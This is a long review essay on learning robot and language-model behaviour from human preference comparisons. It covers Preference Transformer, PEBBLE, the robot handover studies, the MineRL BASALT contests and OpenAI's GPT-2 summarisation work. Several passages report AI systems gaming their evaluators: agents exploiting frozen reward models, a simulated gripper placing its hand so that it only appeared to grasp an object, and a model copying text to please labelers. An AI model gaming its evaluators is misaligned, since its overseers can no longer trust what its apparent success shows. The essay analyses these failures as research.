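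Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, answered 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves, usually in ten minutes or less. They doubted that people judge a clip by adding up its moments equally, and replaced the usual sum of rewards with

$$\sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

where the reward $r_t$ can depend on everything earlier in the clip and the weight $w_t$ represents how important that moment is. They compared this model with an ordinary reward model like that of 2017 and with one that had a memory but gave all moments equal weight. The table gives the average scores of agents trained on the human answers, measured by each task's coded reward or success rate. The first column gives those of agents trained on the true reward.

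| Tasks | True reward | Ordinary model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

When a program answered the comparisons, the two simpler models did better on some of the easier tasks, including hopping and walking. Tests with only computed answers would have shown less need for the new model.

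Kim and colleagues also compared their own answers with the program's and found high rates of disagreement on all tasks. In one example from a maze, a person could see which way the robot was heading, but the program's answer did not depend on direction. The researchers treat the human answer as correct. The disagreement rate alone cannot establish that, since careless human answers would also make it high. But in the hopping and walking tasks, agents trained on the human answers with the new model did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, which would be surprising if most of the disagreements had been human mistakes.

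The second team found a difference in the opposite direction. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained a policy to act more like the clips people preferred and less like those they rejected, without first fitting a reward. They compared it with two versions of Preference Transformer that used different reinforcement learning algorithms. One version did much worse with computed answers than with human ones, while the other version and the team's own method did about equally well with both.

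Human answers probably contain different information from computed answers. If they were just computed answers with random errors added, replacing people with a program should never make the results so much worse. Which kind of answer is more useful depends on the algorithm that learns from them.

An and colleagues' method, which learned from human answers, also outscored two standard methods that had the true reward in two tasks where a robotic hand handles a pen. It averaged 75.7, compared with 43.3 and 52.6. The learning algorithm is a likely explanation, as in Enduro. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and the researchers suspect that the standard methods perform badly with so many. Since their own method changed both the algorithm and the source of the goal, the result is not evidence that people's answers were a better guide than the reward.

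The two papers also give reason to be cautious about modest differences in score. On one set of hopping recordings, Kim and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for Preference Transformer. An and colleagues ran the same method on the same human answers and got 59.7, with large variation between runs. That 25-point gap is as big as many of the gaps that researchers attribute to the judges. An and colleagues also left out the maze tasks, where Kim and colleagues had reported their largest advantage, citing a crucial bug in the simulation.

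### Answers from a crowd

In both 2023 papers, many of the answers came from the researchers who had developed Preference Transformer. They preferred their own judgment because they considered crowd workers' answers noisy and the workers laborious to train. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argued instead that developers would increasingly depend on crowds and should test their methods on crowd answers. They noted that earlier benchmarks, including B-Pref, had used programs as judges. They collected crowd answers for 30 tasks, covering about 15 million steps of recorded behavior, and filtered the answers twice to remove unreliable ones. Agents trained with the remaining answers were competitive with agents trained on well-designed coded rewards.

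A public collection of human answers removes one of the main advantages of a synthetic oracle, because people need to answer only once and any number of researchers can then repeat an experiment on the same data. But the answers cannot cover new behavior that an agent learns later. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In three of nine games, the agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their real scores collapsed while the models' rewards kept rising. Offline methods reduce this risk by keeping the agent close to the recorded behavior, which also limits how much it can improve on that behavior.

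Zhou and Biyik later used the crowd answers from *Uni-RLHF* to test whether a learner still benefits from choosing its own questions. With computed answers, three of the five methods they compared learned significantly faster from chosen questions than from random ones. The method that gained the most used a group of separately trained reward models, much like the 2017 arrangement. With the crowd's answers, none of the five methods benefited from choosing questions.

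The number of wrong answers may not be the reason. About 5% to 15% of the computed answers were also wrong, a range that includes the error rates of the Atari contractors in 2018, although the crowd workers may have erred more often. The workers' errors may also have followed a different pattern. The program made random mistakes, mostly on close calls, whereas workers with different standards can contradict each other consistently. In that case, asking about a pair on which the models disagree helps little, because the answer depends on which worker sees it. The crowd test also used five runs per task instead of twelve, so it could have missed a small benefit.

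Choosing which questions to ask, instead of picking them at random, had never reliably improved learning. It made results worse on some tasks in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did no better than random selection. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues reported that it greatly reduced the number of questions needed on the mountain car problem, but that result relied on a program whose answers exactly matched the model of answers built into their learning algorithm. People's answers might not have produced the same reduction.

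## Behaviors taught by human choice with no score to check them

People taught machines by choosing between examples long before the backflip of 2017, when no program could score the result. Some wanted a fluid animation that looked right, and others wanted a robot that could hand over a bottle comfortably. Most of these projects were outside the standard test problems of preference-based reinforcement learning, and some did not use reinforcement learning at all.

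### Pictures, animations and conversations

In interactive evolution, a program makes random variations of something, a person picks the ones to keep, and the program varies those again. Christiano and colleagues cite two examples among earlier uses of human preferences outside reinforcement learning. One is Picbreeder, a 2008 website where people evolved pictures together, and the other is a 2016 project in which Sørensen, Olsen and Risi bred a variety of behaviors for the video game character Super Mario. The Mario project had a similar aim to the 2017 demonstrations, because a single game score does not measure variety.

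Basic interactive evolution has no reward model, so a person has to judge every candidate, including the poor ones. If the person views ten candidates in each of 50 generations, the program tries only 500 in total. For the 2017 backflip, the judge saw 900 pairs of clips. At one to two seconds per clip, that is 30 to 60 minutes of footage, about 1% of the robot's 70 hours of practice, and the reward model scored the rest. The method Akrour's group published in 2012 lies between the two because it combined a model of the person's preferences with an evolutionary search for policies, as Wirth and colleagues describe.

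Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, also fitted such a model. An animator who wants a fluid to move in a certain way has to set parameters whose effects are hard to predict. Their program showed users animations made with different settings, asked for feedback, and used it to choose the next settings. It could also draw on earlier sessions or an expert's knowledge. Users needed little expertise beyond recognizing when a simulation "looks right", and the program kept improving even when users were looking for different animations.

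*Interactive Bayesian optimization* (2010), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, reports that choosing between examples in this kind of interface was much more efficient than adjusting the parameters by hand. But an animation is easier to evaluate than a robot, because it is finished once users like what they see, whereas a robot has to keep behaving well in new situations after the judge has stopped watching.

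Conversation is also hard to score, especially when it has no specific task such as booking a ticket. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) converted people's ratings of dialogues into pairwise preferences and fitted a reward function to those preferences. A dialogue rated 5 therefore counted as better than one rated 3, but not by any particular amount. This makes sense because one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would have treated all the dialogues as equally good examples.

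The method outperformed the competing algorithms in Sugiyama and colleagues' experiments. They also suggested using the learned reward to evaluate dialogue systems, but a system trained on a learned reward will naturally do well when graded by that same reward, so people would still need to check the result. The comparisons were less direct than in 2017, since people rated whole dialogues and a program worked out which of two was better.

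### Moving a knife past a person

A robot can carry a knife across a room by many paths, and a person nearby will like some of them much less than others. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues taught such preferences to Baxter, a two-armed robot, for 16 grocery checkout tasks. A longer paper on the method, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), added 35 household tasks on another robot, the PR2.

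The robot plans several possible movements and ranks them by a learned score. The user watches the top five in a simulator and clicks on the best. With Baxter, the user can also take hold of the real arm and correct a point on its path. The score is a weighted sum of features, and each answer changes the weights $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{shown})$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a movement, and "shown" is the movement the robot ranked first. Suppose the shown movement tilts a vase by 0.6 on some scale, and the user chooses one that tilts it by 0.1. The weight on tilting falls by 0.5, so the robot will rank tilting movements lower next time.

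The researchers designed the features by hand. Seventy-five described the arm's posture, the object's motion and its distance from nearby surfaces. Others depended on whether the objects were, for example, heavy, fragile, sharp or electronic, which let the robot learn to keep water away from a laptop.

Jain and colleagues adapted an earlier proof to show that the chosen movements should approach the best available ones as the user gives more answers. After $T$ answers, the average shortfall is at most proportional to

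$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

$\alpha$ is the share of the gap between the robot's movement and the best one that the user's choice is supposed to close, on average. $\xi_t$ measures how far answer $t$ falls short of that. Four times as many answers halve the first term, but the second does not shrink if the user's answers keep falling short. The user therefore only has to find a better movement, not the best one. Although the goal was unwritten in practice, the proof assumes that the user has a hidden score that is a weighted sum of the same features.

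Five undergraduates from outside the project taught Baxter ten tasks each, and two more taught the PR2. They continued until they were satisfied, which on Baxter took an average of about three clicks, two corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. They then scored the results from 1 to 5. On average, the Baxter users gave their own results 3.8 and other users' results 3.6, and two of the five preferred the others' results to their own. Users seem to have found most of what others taught acceptable, though five users are too few to show how much preferences vary.

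Experts also rated 1,300 checkout movements and 2,100 household movements from 1 to 5, and the researchers withheld these ratings from the learner. They divided the rating of each method's top-ranked movement by the highest rating available. The table gives this ratio, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, for the learned score and for a planner whose preferences the researchers coded by hand.

| Tasks | Learned score | Hand-coded preferences |
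|---|---|---|
| Checkout, mainly about the object itself | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Checkout, with other objects nearby | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Checkout, with a person nearby | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Household, all tasks | 0.85 | 0.44 |

If the best movement has a rating of 5, a result of 0.90 corresponds to a rating of 4.5 and 0.33 to less than 2. The researchers could easily code a rule to keep a glass of water upright, but they found other preferences hard to specify, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones. The hand-coded planner was only one attempt, and more programming might have narrowed the gap.

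This is stronger evidence than the 2017 paper later offered for its novel behaviors, because people outside the project did the teaching and ratings that the learner had never seen supported the result. However, two of the Baxter users gave low scores to movements from a system trained on an expert's ratings, which suggests that they wanted something different from what the expert wanted.

### Handing over a bottle

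Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, wanted a robot to pass a water bottle to a person who might be sitting, walking or running past. They thought it unclear which measurable quantities make a handover fluid, but people hand things over every day and can easily judge how well a robot does it. They used a real robot arm with seven joints and a three-fingered hand, and a camera tracked the person's hand.

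The robot started with a controller the researchers had written to bring a bottle toward a person, and the learning program adjusted seven numbers in it. Four set how stiffly the arm resisted being pushed or turned, and one set how the fingers opened as the person took the bottle's weight. The other two set the distances at which the robot began and stopped following the person's hand with its camera. The program also learned how these numbers should change with the speed of the hand.

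After a handover, the person could compare it with another one or rate it from 1 to 10. People mostly gave ratings to handovers that were very good or very bad. The program combined both kinds of answer into one estimate of the reward. If two handovers have rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{R_1-R_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ describes how much the person's judgments vary. With a $\sigma$ of 1, a difference of 1 in reward gives a probability of 76%, close to the 73% of the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike comparisons, the ratings also fix the reward's zero point.

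The program first updated the controller after 40 handovers and then after every ten more. Over five complete runs, the average estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. This is weak evidence by itself, because the estimate comes from a model fitted to the answers of the people teaching the robot.

The physical measurements are more convincing. When the receiver was standing still, good handovers took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, similar to handovers between two people. Disliked ones typically lasted one or two seconds because the robot let go too late. When the receiver was moving, people preferred an arm that gave way more easily and fingers that held on more firmly. In the examples Kupcsik and colleagues plotted, the preferred handover to a moving person also put much less force on the hand.

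These measurements could help somebody write a reward that the researchers could not write beforehand. A programmer who knows that people like short handovers and small forces can put both into a formula, although it would still need weights and might leave out other things people care about. Human choices can therefore help researchers find out what a goal consists of, as well as train a machine to meet it. Kupcsik and colleagues tested only one object and a few people, so such a formula might not apply to other objects, such as a cup of hot tea.

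### The three novel behaviors of 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues set new goals for two of the robots and one of the games from their experiments with hidden scores. They taught Hopper, the one-legged robot, to do backflips using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They report that it learned to flip consistently, land upright and repeat. They also taught the simulated robot Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour. In Enduro, they trained an agent to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them, using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of the game, but changes in the background confused it.

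The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviors themselves. Readers of DeepMind's announcement could easily miss this, because Leike and colleagues write that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert can be enough, and give the backflip as an example of what the system can learn. Contractors taught most of the tasks with hidden scores but none of the novel behaviors, so the demonstrations do not show that somebody unfamiliar with the algorithm could teach one.

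For tasks without a reward function, Christiano and colleagues describe starting with a goal in ordinary language, asking a person how well the agent fulfilled it, and publishing videos of the attempts. They did not report a success rate or an independent judge's opinion for any of the three behaviors, so the evidence is the videos. A viewer can see the robot do a backflip but can't tell how often it fails or whether a second training run would produce the same result.

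Better measurements were possible without a reward from the environment. A program could have counted the robot's complete rotations or measured how long only one foot touched the ground. People could also have counted successes on video, as Xie and colleagues later did for their backflips. Without a coded reward, the researchers could not compare the agent's score with that of ordinary training, but they could still have reported a success rate.

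Even so, the videos are good evidence that the simulated robot's behavior depended mostly on which clips people preferred. The robot is very unlikely to do repeated backflips by accident, and the same robot had learned to hop forward when people preferred clips in which it moved farther to the right. Video is less reliable when success is hard to see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. Without those lines, someone watching a video of the finished behavior from the same angle could have made the same mistake as the judges.

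At each moment, the backflip reward that the researchers had written by hand in two hours was

$$b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05s)$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $m$ is larger when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, and $s$ is the speed of backward travel. Ignoring the last two terms, a robot that rotates at a speed of 5 earns 6.5 at a height of 1 and 7.25 at a height of 1.5, so it does best to spin fast and high. No term describes a clean landing or a graceful movement. Still, the robot did flip, so the environment lacked a reward that somebody could write. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which describes it as unclear how to write a reward for the novel behaviors. The researchers found the flip taught by comparisons more elegant, but they were judging one pair of animations and had worked on both.

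### Fifty comparisons for a backflip

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons instead of the 900 used in 2017. They also used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. As in the earlier work, the researchers judged the clips themselves. Each clip lasted one second, and no experiment took more than an hour of their time.

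During PEBBLE's initial exploration, the robot receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the robot's current state and $s_k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the states that the robot has visited. The reward is high when that neighbor is far away. A robot that moves at random mostly twitches, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of twitching. After exploration, the first clips show more varied and coherent movements, so the person is more likely to see something that resembles the beginning of a flip.

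PEBBLE also reuses all of the robot's past experience, recalculating the rewards after each update to the reward model. A new comparison can therefore change what the robot learns from everything it has done so far. The 2017 method trained the policy only on recent behavior, because rewards calculated for older behavior went out of date whenever the reward model changed.

Lee and colleagues tested these two changes on the four-legged robot using computed answers and found that both helped, but they did not repeat the test on the novel behaviors. Nobody scored the 2017 or 2021 backflip, so it is unclear whether the robot did as well with 50 comparisons as with 900. The evidence that PEBBLE reduces human effort therefore comes mainly from tasks with a hidden score, where it needed fewer answers than a version of the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm.

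One of PEBBLE's demonstrations gives better evidence of human control than a single video would. The researchers trained the same robot to perform variations on a behavior, such as waving different legs or spinning in opposite directions. If the robot waves whichever leg the judge prefers, the cause is probably the judge's answers rather than a quirk of the simulator that makes one leg easier to wave.

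In another demonstration, a two-legged robot trained on a coded reward for walking achieved the maximum score but walked on only one leg. With 200 comparisons from a person, it learned to walk on both. Most viewers would presumably prefer the second robot, so this is close to a case in which people have a better goal than the coded reward. However, Lee and colleagues show five still frames of each robot and do not report asking anybody outside the project which one they preferred. A programmer could probably also correct the one-legged walk once somebody had noticed it.

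Like the 2017 paper, PEBBLE used computed answers for its measurements and videos of novel behaviors to show what else the method could do. Lee and colleagues say that rewards for these behaviors are difficult to engineer, but their examples again include the backflip, for which OpenAI had published a reward in 2017.

### Robots among people in 2025 and 2026

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to a task that depends on people's comfort, handing an object to somebody who is moving. Their robot learned from 1,000 recorded handovers between people, and they added preference learning to make its handovers more effective. In user studies, handovers were more comfortable and took significantly less time when the robot adjusted to the receiver's movements than when it assumed the receiver was standing still.

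These studies measured the outcome the researchers cared about, whereas the 2017 and 2021 videos could not measure a goal such as comfort. But the studies compared moving handovers with stationary ones, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from preferences rather than from the 1,000 demonstrations.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, trained a robot to drive through crowds. They argue that hand-written rewards do not capture broad social norms, and may fail to teach a robot to follow the lanes that form when groups of people walk together. This is the usual argument for asking people to compare clips, but Chen and colleagues considered human answers too expensive and subjective, and had a program compare them instead.

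The program prefers a clip without a collision to one with a collision. If that does not settle the matter, it prefers the clip in which the robot made more progress toward its destination. Getting dangerously close to pedestrians only changes the strength of the preference. If the first clip shows more progress, the program records a preference of $0.7-\alpha$ for it, where

$$\alpha = 0.1\,\tanh\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}\right)$$

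and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the shares of time that the robot spent too close to people in the two clips. The fraction is at most 1, and the hyperbolic tangent of 1 is 0.76, so the recorded preference never falls below about 0.62. The program favors the faster clip however often the robot nearly hits someone.

Chen and colleagues report better results in simulation than earlier methods, and they also tested the robot in the real world. The work uses preference-learning algorithms, including the Preference Transformer of 2023, but its comparisons follow a goal that the researchers wrote themselves. That goal puts progress ahead of keeping a distance, which is the kind of decision that preference learning was supposed to leave to people. It is hard to see how a robot could learn from these comparisons to follow a lane of walkers when doing so would slow it down.

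### What was new in 2017

The table compares the main cases in which people supplied the judgments.

| Work | Who judged | What the learner could change | Model of the judge's preferences | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brochu and colleagues, 2010 | Users of an animation tool | Settings of a fluid animation | An estimate for each combination of settings | Comparison with other learning methods |
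| Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | People who rated dialogues | How a system conducts a dialogue | A reward fitted to the order of the ratings | Comparison with other algorithms |
| Jain and colleagues, 2013 and 2016 | Users from outside the project | Which planned movement an arm makes | A weighted sum of hand-made features | Users' scores and experts' ratings |
| Kupcsik and colleagues, 2016 | A small number of people | Seven numbers in a controller | An estimate based on those numbers and the speed of the hand | Estimated reward, time and force |
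| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | The researchers | Every action of a robot or game character | A neural network | Video |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | The researchers | Every action of a robot | A neural network | Video and still frames |

Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2017 method the first to represent this kind of learned reward with a deep neural network, and say this made experiments on harder robot and Atari tasks possible. Researchers in the field had already used smaller neural networks. Wirth and colleagues list a 2012 method by Fürnkranz's group that used one to predict which of two actions was better. But most earlier reward models were weighted sums of hand-made features, and the few more flexible ones did not scale well to problems with many dimensions.

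Learning without hand-made features took more answers from people. Jain's users needed to give only about five per task, partly because the researchers had already told the robot which objects were fragile and had given it a way to measure tilting. The 2017 program needed hundreds of answers because it had to work out from them which aspects of the robot's movement mattered. Wirth and colleagues wrote at the time that the neural network solved the scaling problem but required many preferences. PEBBLE's 50 comparisons suggest that much of the increase came from the learning algorithm and not from the neural network.

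The simulated robots had more to learn than the physical ones, even though they did not always have more joints to control. Hopper, for example, has three motors according to OpenAI's reward code, whereas the arm that handed over the bottle had seven joints. But Kupcsik's robot could already hand over a bottle when training began, and Jain's robots had a planner that found a path to the destination. Hopper started with random movements and had to learn what to do with each motor at each moment. That required about 70 hours of practice, which a simulator can provide quickly but a person waiting to receive a bottle cannot.

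Researchers had already worked on goals that were hard to write down before 2017, and those goals were probably harder to specify than a backflip. Sugiyama's group wanted good conversation, and Kupcsik's wanted a handover that felt natural. Neither quality has a generally accepted formula even now. If the 2017 behaviors were important because nobody could write a reward for them, the earlier work has a stronger claim to importance for the same reason.

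The role of the judge's choices changed in 2017, at least for robots. In earlier robot experiments, the choices refined how a robot did something its programmers had already enabled it to do. Without them, the robot would still have delivered the bottle, but less comfortably. In 2017, the choices determined what the robot did, because Hopper had neither a controller nor a demonstration for the flip. People who bred behaviors for Super Mario in 2016 had a similar role, but they had no reward model to score the candidates they did not see. With such a model, an hour of choosing between clips was enough to teach Hopper the flip.

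## How success is judged without a score, in contests and in language models

When the person who trained a system also grades it, the grade can't reveal that person's mistakes. The simulated gripper of 2017 seemed to grasp an object only because of the camera angle, yet it could have passed any test that relied on its judge. A reward model fitted to the judge's answers would have predicted further answers well, and the judge would have agreed that the finished robot was grasping things. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

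The researchers solved the problem by adding white lines as a depth cue, without a new judge or algorithm. They could do this only because somebody had already noticed the trick, and finding mistakes that nobody has noticed takes other methods.

One check is to have different people do the grading, since they can catch errors that came from the first judge's carelessness or unusual taste. But if they had watched the gripper through the same camera, they probably would not have noticed that it only appeared to grasp the object.

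Graders can also compare two finished systems, and a program can turn many such verdicts into a rating for each system, as in chess. These ratings measure progress where no score exists, but only relative to the other systems, so a gripper that only appears to grasp an object could still rank first if all the others did the same.

Evaluators can use a checklist of particular features of the behavior, such as whether the object moves when the hand does. Checking this would have shown that the gripper wasn't holding the object, but only if the person writing the list had thought to include it.

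### Four tasks in Minecraft

The largest test of this kind outside language models was a pair of contests called MineRL BASALT, held in 2021 and 2022. In their proposal for the first contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argued that game scores are poor tests of learning from people because the environment often reveals the goal. In many Atari games, agents that receive no reward and only seek out new situations still score well, since wrong moves get them stuck or killed. On Hopper, a learner that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by hiding the ends of runs.

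The organizers therefore chose Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks and can pursue almost any goal. They set four tasks and described each in a short paragraph of English, with no reward function:

- find a cave;
- build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build an animal pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it;
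- build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Entrants could use any method that did not extract hidden information from the game. They received recordings of people doing the tasks, and a baseline program that imitated those recordings.

Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and decided which had done better. A system called TrueSkill turned the verdicts into ratings. It gives each agent an estimated skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, so a new agent's rating moves quickly and a well-tested agent's moves slowly. To combine the four tasks, the organizers converted each rating $x$ to

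$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. The lower limit of 1 matters when all the agents behave alike. If $\sigma$ were 0.2, an agent only 0.3 above the mean would otherwise get a score of 1.5, and one nearly meaningless difference could decide the contest.

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that even on cave-finding, the easiest task, the best entries succeeded far less often than people do. The winning team, KAIROS, combined imitation with hand-written rules and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 images that people had labeled. Its average score of 0.67 came almost entirely from the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81. The second-place team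 averaged 0.61 with imitation alone.

The third team, NotYourRL, was the only one to try a reward model fitted to comparisons, following the 2018 Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues. It ran out of time to collect human judgments and instead used fixed rules that ranked a clip of a person above a clip of the agent, the agent above random behavior, and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on every task, but it apparently learned to tell a person from a program without learning what the person was trying to do. Training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its final entry.

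Human comparisons therefore contributed nothing to the top three entries in 2021, but two teams built their methods around them in 2022. The table gives average scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Entry | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Hand-written scripts, image recognition and imitation | 0.73 |
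| UniTeam | Copying a person's actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| voggite | Improved imitation | 0.06 |
| Organizers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward fitted to human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model fitted to comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

KAIROS had given up the mixture of rules and imitation that won the year before in order to follow the organizers' intentions more closely. It finished below the imitation baseline, though by too little to mean much, and won a research prize instead. (Its fall from 0.67 to −0.36 exaggerates the change, because the scores depend on who else takes part, and the first contest's table had no human players at the top.)

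This is weak evidence against learning from comparisons. For the final check, each team could use at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on a single graphics processor across all four tasks. KABasalt spent much of its effort getting incompatible software to work. The recordings also gave imitation an advantage it would not have had with the backflip, which nobody could demonstrate. The tasks were also longer, since experienced players took about six and a half minutes to build a house, while a backflip fits into a clip of a second or two. Still, the contests suggest that where demonstrations are plentiful, adding comparisons is not an easy way to do better.

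Grading the agents was slow as well. In 2022, 65 crowd workers spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each, while the contractors in 2017 had needed only seconds. Many comparisons also failed to produce a winner. In 2021, judges called a draw 80% of the time, and Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might well have reordered the top three teams. Draws fell to between 28% and 44% in 2022, when the agents were better and the judges came from a different source. The organizers also asked judges to explain each choice in writing, which helped them find and remove 417 careless answers.

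The 2022 judges also filled in a checklist, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the contest's data, reports the results. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did but did badly on everything else, including choosing a location and taking a good photograph. In the cave task, it was fairly good at reaching places likely to have caves but poor at finding one, which suggests that its cave detector was at fault. A single rating would have hidden both results. The paper also recommends using the random agent to check the judges. That agent should do badly on every question except the one about causing the least harm, so if judges rate it well on others, they probably weren't paying attention.

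None of this shows that the judges wanted the right things. In their 2021 proposal, the organizers concede that judges might overlook important qualities or give too much weight to unimportant ones, but they treat this as a minor problem for a contest, where entrants are supposed to please the judges. They acknowledge that in real use it would also be important to know whether the judges' verdicts reflect anything of value.

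BASALT is still the clearest case of researchers outside the language-model field adopting human judgment of unscored tasks as a standard test. They did this four years after the backflip experiment, partly because existing benchmarks frustrated them. Even so, they suggested that entrants practice on Minecraft tasks that had rewards, with a program answering the comparisons instead of people.

### Language models that learned to copy

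In 2019 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, applied its method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how they trained it to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

Labelers from the company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. A reward model learned to predict their choices by a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for four options. The language model then trained on a modified reward:

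$$R = r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would have given it. The second term penalizes drifting from ordinary language. For Reddit summaries $\beta$ was 0.03, so an answer that training had made a million times more likely lost about 0.41, a little under half the typical spread in scores. Without the penalty, a model trained to be cheerful wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

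On the two style tasks, training on 5,000 human choices was enough for labelers to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. The researchers also trained a model using, instead of human choices, a program that had learned to tell positive from negative product reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, so the program was a noticeably worse guide to the goal here than human choices were.

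The summaries looked even more successful, although the model mostly copied them from the original text. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model produced summaries that labelers preferred to those written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. These numbers worried Ziegler and colleagues. When they examined the summaries, they found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on the news, though it had learned to skip preambles such as greetings.

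The researchers gave two explanations for why labelers preferred copied summaries. The first is that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a sentence taken straight from an article is usually true. By the researchers' count, 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. This explains why copying earned good ratings, but not why labelers preferred it to good summaries written by people. The second explanation is that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, because copying is very easy to spot, and the model learned to copy in response.

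The most telling evidence that the labelers and the researchers had different ideas of a good summary is that labelers usually preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied unchanged, to a human-written summary. They did so 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on the news, and they slightly preferred the copied sentences to the trained model's summaries as well. Labelers also agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other. Two researchers picked the same best answer about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only about 40% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%.

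Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who had trained it, because good grades show only that the model has learned what those labelers reward. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves, as Christiano and colleagues had done with videos.

An automatic measure could not have settled the matter either. Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The model that had learned from comparisons scored lower on ROUGE than the imitating model on both kinds of text, yet labelers preferred its summaries 97% and 80% of the time. The researchers did not fully trust either the ROUGE scores or the labelers' preferences.

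An accident during the project showed how closely labelers' instructions can shape a model's behavior. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the worst text by the labelers' standards while still writing fluently. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low marks, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep, so they didn't discover this until training had finished. They proposed letting any labeler stop a training run.

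### Human preference as both lesson and test

The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), kept the method but changed how the researchers worked with labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made careless work easier to catch. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checked their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

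Stiennon and colleagues defined success as writing short summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they used labelers because they could not do all the comparing themselves. Agreement between labelers and researchers therefore has a clear meaning, but even high agreement can't reveal a mistake that both groups share. That may not matter much for summaries. On subjects where people disagree about good behavior, they warned, researchers should not set the standard alone, and the people affected should help define it.

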